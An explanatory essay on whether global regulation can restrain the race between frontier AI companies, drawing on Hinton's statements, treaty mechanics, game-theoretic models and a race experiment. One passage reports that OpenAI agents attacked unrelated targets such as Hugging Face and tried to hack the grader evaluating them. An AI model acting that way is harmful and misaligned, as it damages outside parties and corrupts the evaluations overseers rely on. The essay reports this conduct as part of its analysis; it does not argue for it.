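# Whether global regulation can restrain competition between large technology firms developing AI

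## The question, and how an international rule would reach a company

A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many people inside and outside them think the competition leaves too little time for safety work. One proposed remedy is global regulation, in which many states adopt rules together and then apply them to the companies on their territory. Even people who share the concern about safety disagree about whether such rules could work.

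Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years there. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that until the year before, Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release something that might cause harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Search was Google's core business, so Google hurried to release the same kind of technology. Hinton expected the contest between Google, Microsoft and others to grow into a global race that would not stop without some sort of global regulation. But he thought such regulation might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or a country is working on AI in secret. His best hope was that leading scientists would work together on ways of controlling AI, and would not scale it up further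 until they understood whether they could control it.

In a Twitter post on 1 May, which The Next Web reproduced, Hinton wrote that his old employer, Google, "has acted very responsibly". Later that week he told a conference that under capitalism "you can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft", and that competition between countries such as the US and China has the same effect, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. On this account, the companies would face the same pressure to compete whoever ran them.

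He was pessimistic about remedies at the time. He told Reuters that a pause in development was "utterly unrealistic", and he told CNN that China would carry on if the US stopped (Fortune, 2023). *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that he did suggest a treaty against weaponized AI, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. He also thought rivals might have one reason to cooperate, because everyone, including the winner of the race, loses if AI escapes human control.

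By 2026 Hinton was calling for specific kinds of regulation. In April he told a Geneva conference that opponents of regulation "want a very fast car with no steering wheel", as the Malay Mail reported in *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). In September he briefed US senators and joined the call to slow AI development, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). In November he called for an authority like the US drug regulator, to which companies would have to give statistical evidence that a model "does more good than harm before it is released", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He also backs a plan for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and shared intergovernmental standards. The president of Finland and 32 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, have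 endorsed the plan, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026).

These proposals do not answer his 2023 objection. An authority that approves models before release sees only the models that companies submit, and a model that a company keeps for its own use can also cause trouble. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. A check at release would come too late to prevent an incident during testing.

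### The collective action problem

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and each would like three more months to test it. If both wait, neither loses ground and both products are safer. If only one waits, the other takes its customers and its investors' attention. Neither can be sure the other will wait, so both release without the extra testing. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all showed restraint, but each has an incentive not to. A race to the bottom occurs when each company lowers its precautions because its rivals might, and all end up less careful than they would like.

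A leading company could slow down tomorrow, but the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that it is held back by competition from other companies, the approach of record stock market offerings, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. Governments therefore face the same problem as companies. A national law can assure each American company that its American rivals must slow down too, but it can't assure the American government that companies in China will do the same, which is the case for an international rule. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that made this argument and urged the US government to support international coordination. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument as saying that no single company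 or country can slow things down alone.

Some writers question how tightly competition traps these companies. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that the people apparently caught in the trap include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks what stops the four of them from reaching an agreement. Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he acknowledges in the same passage that the race to the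 bottom is "very real".

The effect of a rule depends heavily on what the leaders of these companies want. If they would prefer to be careful but competition prevents it, a rule that binds everyone would let them do so, and they have reason to help an inspector. Hinton no longer believes this of all of them. In the November interview, he said that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta understand the risks but would "rather have the money". Companies whose leaders put money first would lobby against a rule and look for ways around it once it passed, so it would need much stronger enforcement.

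### Who is competing

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, and Meta compete with them, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The order among the three leaders changes as new models come out, and the gaps between them are months at most. With leads that short, a company could lose its place by running a three-month safety test.

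Microsoft's role has changed since the events Hinton described. In 2023 it was OpenAI's main backer and put OpenAI's technology into its own products. By the end of 2025 it had also agreed to invest in Anthropic and had set up a team to train its own frontier models. It was selling computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud business, Azure. A rule on AI training could therefore apply to Microsoft both as a developer and as the owner of data centers that other developers use.

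All three leaders have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government's consent matters more to an international rule than any other government's. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to letting "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" set the limits for everyone, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### From treaty to company

A treaty binds the states that join it. Before a company such as OpenAI has to change anything, governments must agree on a text and ratify it. Each must then write the obligation into its own law, with definitions and penalties. A national authority then has to apply that law to particular companies by demanding documents, sending inspectors, imposing fines or refusing permission. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. Each member must forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what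 the treaty forbids to states, and must name a national authority to oversee this.

An international rule may never reach a company, because governments may not agree on one or may be unable to enforce it. Portfolio reports that President Trump rejects international regulation of AI and prefers to let the companies regulate themselves, so the plan that Hinton supports currently lacks the backing of the country where the leading developers are based. The other governments could still set conditions for companies that sell in their markets, but they could not easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. However, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump in September 2026 to negotiate a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.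 Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible in theory but called the coordination it needs "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

Even a signed agreement can stall before it becomes national law. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress may then have to pass a statute to give it effect. "Passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly," Amodei wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Legislatures can also write the same obligation more or less strictly, which encourages leakage, the movement of regulated activity to companies or countries that the rule does not cover.

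The last step, in which the authority enforces the rule on the company, can fail even when the law is in force. US export controls on advanced AI chips are an example, although they are national law with no treaty behind them. They had been law for years when, on 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's most advanced chips were still reaching China. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), US officials are investigating one of Nvidia's customers for smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after closed-door testimony that Nvidia's own controls had probably been those of "a video game chip making company". Huang told the senators that the company was strengthening its preparedness.

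This last link can fail at either verification or enforcement. Verification is how others find out whether a company or state is following a rule, and enforcement is what happens to one that has broken it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators later found that it was likely responsible for chlorine and sarin attacks on civilians in 2017 and 2018, as Hamilton notes. Verification worked in that case, but the finding came too late to protect the victims. Hinton worries that AI work could be done in secret, which would make penalties useless because nobody would know whom to penalize.

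Current proposals differ in whether they provide verification, enforcement or both. Amodei proposes a form of verification in which frontier developers take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that this arrangement remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies make their commitments firm and public. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no legal penalty. The Toda Peace Institute asks for both verification that can work between rivals who trust each other little and a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition, with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

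### Four degrees of restraint

"Global regulation" can mean modest agreements or very ambitious ones. In his September essay, Amodei ranked four agreements that the United States and its adversaries might reach, from easiest to hardest, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

The easiest international rule to agree on is a ban on a few dangerous uses. States would agree, for example, that nobody may use AI to produce biological weapons and that companies may not let their users do so. Hardly any company earns money from this, so states would give up little by signing.

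A more demanding option is shared testing before release, in which governments would have models tested for risks such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. The plan endorsed by Finland's president and the 32 other countries is an example.

A speed limit on AI that improves AI is harder still. It would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. One form is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei argues that a country that goes from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" loses little strategic advantage and may gain a great deal of safety.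 He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

The hardest is a general slowdown or pause, under which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text for postponing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until developers can build it safely, with a staged path toward the full agreement. Pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is different from stopping. Amodei argues for pacing, and in his November essay calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

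The ranking is one executive's judgment, and his own company would be bound by any resulting agreement. It also covers only how hard the agreements would be to reach. The easier ones would generally restrain competition less. A ban on biological weapons would leave companies free to race at everything else. Shared testing would remove the reward for skipping tests, though a company that passed them could still gain by being first. Only the speed limit and the general slowdown would act on the pace of the race itself, and Amodei expects governments to find those two hardest to accept.

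There are several kinds of evidence on whether any of this could work. Formal models and simulation games isolate the incentives, but their payoffs and players are invented. The companies' conduct since 2022, the first binding laws and the declarations governments have signed provide real and recent evidence. Treaties on other industries have much longer records, but these help only as far as AI resembles those industries. Studies of whether an inspector could detect hidden AI work are most relevant to the doubt Hinton raised in 2023.

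## What game theory says about racing firms and the states that would regulate them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. A theorist writes down the players, their options and what each would gain, and then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This method helps to work out how large the penalty for breaking an AI rule has to be and whom the rule has to cover.

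### A fine that works, and a rival it can't reach

In the earlier case, two companies, here called A and B, can each either test a new model carefully or rush it to market. The profits in this table are invented and given in billions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| A rushes | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

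Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to rush or take care in developing AI. If B takes care, A earns 5 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 1 by rushing and nothing by taking care. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this form of the collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to take care doesn't solve it, because either company would gain 2 by breaking its promise while the other kept it.

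If a government fines companies that rush, A must weigh the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch A. A gains 2 by rushing if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival also rushes, so an expected penalty above 2 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then earn 3, more than they earned without the rule, and neither pays a fine. If inspectors catch one rusher in four, the fine must exceed 8. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed 40, which is eight times the most that a company can earn by rushing. A company might go bankrupt before it paid that much, so heavier fines can't always make up for weak verification.

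A penalty that is too small can lead one company to rush while the other holds back. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival is careful still does better by rushing (a payoff of 3.5 rather than 3), but a company whose rival rushes does better by holding back (0 rather than -0.5).

Now a third company, C, enters the example from a country without the rule. We assume that a careful company earns nothing if any rival rushes, a lone rusher earns 5, and several rushers earn 1 each. The fine still keeps A and B careful, but C rushes because it earns 5 that way instead of 3. C, the only company that skipped its tests, then leads the market while A and B earn nothing. Without the rule, all three would have rushed and earned 1 each.

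A can escape the rule by moving its work to C's country, where it could rush and earn 1. A and B will each move if doing so costs less than 1. This is called leakage. Once both have moved, three companies are racing as before, and the first government can no longer inspect any of them. A government that expects this has good reason not to pass the rule.

If both governments impose the same penalty, all three companies take care and each earns 3. This is the core of the theoretical case for international rules, because A and B gain from restraint only if the rule also covers C. C's government prefers a worldwide rule to no rule, since C then earns 3 instead of 1, but it would most prefer a rule that binds only A and B, under which C earns 5. No authority can fine C's country for staying out the way a government can fine a company.

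Regulation that covers only some labs may still reduce the danger somewhat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures that come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each lab puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. If one lab cuts that share almost to zero, the level that would be best for the three labs jointly, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If the same limit binds all three labs, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%, so restraining one lab achieves about 27% of what the common limit would. Even that benefit depends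 on the size of the commercial prize for leading. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

Gan also separates rules on safety from rules on speed. If every lab has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the labs respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%. Part of the contrast comes from a simplification in the model, where labs earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff and so lose nothing by diverting computing power from them. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since a company that feels safer has less reason to hold back.

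### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work safely, the result is a disaster for everyone. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can win by choosing a low level of safety when μ is low.

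A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on e, the enmity between them. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

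A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are can only base its decision on an average contest, in which cutting safety a little improves its chances a little. If it knows it is weak, it has reason to take a bigger risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. A leader far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a close rival has to reduce them until the rival no longer finds it worth taking the risks needed to overtake.

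More teams generally increase the risk. In the same example, with no knowledge of capabilities, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to 20%, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. More teams can reduce the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

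Two models from 2026 also connect the number of companies with risk. In one, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms also moves some of those resources from safety to speed.

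In Gan's calculations, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. The increase in each lab's effort depends on the assumption that extra labs do not add to the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan works through.

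For a regulator, this means the problem gets harder as companies catch up with the leaders. It also suggests that competition policy may conflict with safety policy, since competition authorities usually want more competitors.

### When firms can slow down together

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other, but real companies can watch a rival for months and change their pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this situation with two firms and ask when profit alone would lead them to slow down without government intervention.

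At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). Its capability is the total of what it has developed so far. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, which is above zero but below the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The chance of disaster may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

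A firm that advances its own capability at full speed increases its profits at rate α, while a rival doing the same reduces that firm's profits at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits still grow, at rate α − β, when both race at full speed.

Suppose that g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year. Firms that race together increase their profits by 20% a year. Firms that pace together advance at half speed, exactly as fast as safety does, and increase them by 10%. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth a year, and in exchange the firms accept a yearly risk of losing everything, which the model calls the hazard. Joint pacing pays them at least as well as joint racing when

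hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year. If the hazard changes as the firms move further beyond the threshold, the condition uses an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make the race worth the same.

A firm may agree that joint pacing would be better and still race because its rival does. If it slows down alone, it gives up growth from its own products at the full rate α, while the rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 25% a year if α is 0.5 and β is 0.3.

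With these numbers, firms race when the hazard is below 10%, and no promise to pace forever will hold. Between 10% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 25%, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing to the safe pace for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle region, a regulator would have to get both firms to switch to pacing, which each wants to do as long as the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each company was always tempted to race, and only a sufficient penalty could stop it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that tries slowing down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. An agreement that assured each firm of the other's restraint might therefore need only modest penalties. This bears on Grace's question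 about why four chief executives who all fear AI do not agree to slow down. If the hazard they perceive is in the middle region, they mainly lack assurance that the others would slow down too, but if it is in the lowest region, an agreement without penalties would fail.

Faster progress in safety research favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 10% and 25% to 4% and 10%, because racing then adds less growth. Patience also favors pacing when the hazard grows as a race goes on, since patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. But if capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would lose years of growth waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to the danger in the meantime. Firms that might have agreed to pace early on may therefore no longer find it worthwhile later.

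### What happens when progress is hidden

Companies often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay. Each firm holds back as long as it sees the other doing the same, under the threat that either will race once it discovers a breach. But a firm that cheats can run at full speed during the delay without provoking a response. By the time its rival notices, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both have the same maximum speed.

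An agreement can survive a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the same numbers as before, and firms that discount future profits at 25% a year, the formula allows a delay of about five months at a hazard of 11%, just above the lower boundary. At 15%, it allows more than two years, because a firm that cheats has more to fear from the race it would start. Above the upper boundary of 25%, pacing survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders follow their internal progress, and they mention METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as a possible embedded evaluator.

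This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which knowledge of rivals increases the danger, because teams in that model choose only once. A team that discovers a rival is close learns only that it needs to gamble, and neither can later reward the other for holding back. When firms meet repeatedly, each can make its own restraint depend on what it sees the others do, which gives them all a reason to hold back. An inspector might therefore do more good by confirming that every company is within an agreed limit than by publishing a detailed ranking of who is ahead.

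Breaches also have to be detected early enough to allow a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a case in which two countries have paused, one ahead of the other, and the one behind secretly starts again. The leader stays paused until it has detected the breach and restarted its own work. If that takes longer than the other country needs to catch up, the other country may have gained by cheating even though the breach was detected. Because computing power keeps growing during a pause, the time needed to catch up keeps shrinking.

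Suppose the country behind would need 12 months to close the gap with today's computers, computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up in proportion. After a year-long pause, that country could close the same gap in three months or less. Inspectors who need four months to detect a breach and trigger a response would be fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later. A long pause therefore needs either a response time that gets shorter or a planned date for restarting.

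### Why states might pause without being forced

Governments can fine companies, but they have to rely on self-interest to restrain each other, and critics of a pause often argue that self-interest will always make them race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) tests that argument with a model of two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so what drives its result deserves a close look.

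The model has four variables. The capability gap is how far ahead the leading state is. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is the harm from that disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a value of 5 means the harm is five times the benefit. Technological uncertainty is how much the race depends on luck. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, while pausing removes that risk but slows the state down.

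These variables produce four possible situations, or "strategic worlds".

| World | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears a rival's victory more than a disaster |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but would race against a rival that races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The disaster would be so bad that a state pauses whatever its rival does |
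| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (a winner's advantage of 1), and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model's units). Both race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of Trust, and above 8.9 both pause of their own accord. With more uncertainty (0.2), these switching points drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's chances less. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers them. At 0.7, with uncertainty back at 0.1, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

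Subversion is the most difficult of the four for a treaty. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both states do the same thing. If it pauses and the other races, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%. At a cost of 3, the leader still prefers to pause and the laggard still prefers to race. Trust would not help, because the laggard doesn't want a joint pause. It would need a reason to stop, such as a share in the benefits of the leader's AI or the prospect of a penalty. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory result consistent with this, in which players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often.

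Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving toward conditions that favor a pause, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people take the cost of losing control more seriously. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts the cost above 1.6 or any other number.

The model also assumes that both states want superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race for it, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same and leave both less secure. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, US restraint might achieve more than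 the example of company C suggests.

### Why the treaties we need most are the hardest to keep together

With more than two states, getting them to join is a further difficulty, which theorists have studied mainly for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such an agreement. It therefore has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

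*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example of how little such a treaty may achieve. Restraint costs a country 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to each of five countries, including the one that practices it. A country that acts alone loses 1, so none does. If two countries sign a treaty, each gains 6 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 2, while the three outsiders each gain 6 at no cost. A third member would gain 9 at a cost of 4, and the net gain of 5 is less than the 6 it gets by staying out. So the treaty stops at two members, although each country would have a net gain of 11 if all five joined.

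The two members can't credibly threaten to quit unless the others join, because the outsiders know that quitting would cut the members' own gain from 2 to zero. The threat is credible only between the two members. If one leaves, the other will quit too, because it would lose by carrying on alone.

At the other extreme, suppose there are 150 countries, and each one that acts bears a cost of 149 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A treaty of all 150 can hold because if one country left, the rest would gain nothing by cooperating and would stop. But the treaty leaves each country only 1 better off than if none had acted. In Barrett's model, then, large treaties hold together when there is little to gain from them. When there is a lot to gain, the remaining members would rather continue without a country that leaves, so they can't deter it from leaving.

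This result depends on payoffs being linear and the same for every country. With other payoffs, large coalitions can hold together even when the gains are large. Treaties can also change the payoffs, for example by paying poorer countries to join or by restricting trade with outsiders.

Barrett distinguishes joining a treaty from obeying it. States are expected to keep the agreements they sign, but international law doesn't oblige them to sign. He finds that full compliance by members would generally add little or no cooperation, because the hard part is getting states to join and stay. A treaty that can deter a member from leaving can also deter it from cheating, since leaving is the worst a member can do. For AI, this means that excellent inspections would not by themselves bring in a country that prefers to stay out.

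Few countries have AI companies near the frontier. In Barrett's model, two countries facing this dilemma can always sustain full cooperation, so an agreement between the United States and China might hold where one among 150 states would not. But a country outside an AI treaty may attract the companies and talent that the members restrain, and build the dangerous system itself. This is worse than what happens with an environmental treaty, where an outsider enjoys cleaner air without cutting its own emissions. A small AI treaty is therefore stable only as long as the countries outside it remain far behind.

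Barrett is careful not to apply his theory to companies. If a government permits companies to cooperate, they could find it easier than states to keep an agreement, because they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it. Where competition law forbids cooperation, they may not even be able to negotiate openly.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition doesn't always weaken safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But the language model's supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides.

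The risks in this model are toxic output, malicious use and misinformation, and firms have a market incentive to reduce them because a less toxic chatbot, for example, can attract customers. This gives some formal support to the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, but the argument applies less well to a disaster that would hurt careful and careless companies equally. Customers also have little reason to pay extra for protection that everyone else would enjoy too. Since the underinvestment in Tsoy's model occurs at the supplier, a rule for frontier developers would target the right part of the supply chain.

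Policy could also change how far a lab can get ahead of its rivals. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if every lab publishes its findings on capability immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each one's research moves the whole industry closer to danger, so each takes the full danger into account. Real publication would fall well short of this, because companies would keep some research to themselves and a delay of even a few months would restore part of the prize for being first. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

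### What the models take for granted

These models show what would follow if companies and governments had certain incentives, but they can't show that those incentives exist. Several of their assumptions also matter for regulation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at a fixed rate, although frontier developers do much of the safety research themselves and could do more during a slowdown. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats the rate of learning about safety as fixed, and it includes only two identical players, though the paper acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be in the race too.

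Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and acknowledge that elections can push leaders toward short-term choices. Their model contains no companies and Fudenberg and Koh's contains no government, so neither can show what happens when a company lobbies against a rule or a government wants its companies to win. In the example with the fine, the regulator never makes a mistake or gives in to pressure.

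The size of the danger is the hardest input to estimate, and the results are very sensitive to it. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the benefit of a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The main reason for racing also changes. The commercial prize accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%, where the larger part comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

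Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. As an illustration, if each of these figures were the total risk over the 18 months of the takeoff, 5 to 10% would mean a hazard of roughly 3 to 7% a year, 25% would mean about 19%, and 75% would mean more than 90%. With the values of α, β and g used earlier, firms can only race at the lowest estimates, racing and pacing are both possible at the middle one, and universal racing breaks down at the highest. Two executives who disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether an agreement to slow down would hold, even if both understood the incentives perfectly.

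## Experiments and simulation games

Theorists use formal models to work out what companies and states would do, given assumptions about what they want. In an experiment, people play for real money and may be more or less cautious than theorists expect.

### An AI race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person acted for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the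 prize.

Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback, in which a winner lost everything earned in the race. A player who always chose unsafely faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player who finished behind faced no risk of a setback.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Even at 90%, players had a strong incentive to cheat, because a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe. A player who made that one move faced a 10% risk of a setback and could expect to earn about 99 units.

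Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, people chose it 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

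The researchers then looked for other patterns, though such exploratory analysis is more likely to produce chance findings. The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe move were about twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. However, this link narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered form of the analysis, which allows for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others.

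The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Players who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again when they were ahead. These results only weakly support the idea that a lagging state will race while the leader pauses.

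The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had one rival under the same rules. Showing that would require a comparison with people who developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize. Reckless players endangered only themselves, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is harm to everyone. There was no regulator, and the players could not talk or make agreements. Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they leave the testing of monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown to future experiments. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on the research.

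If the copying is real, it gives some support to verification, because people who respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves may also hold back when they can see a rival holding back.

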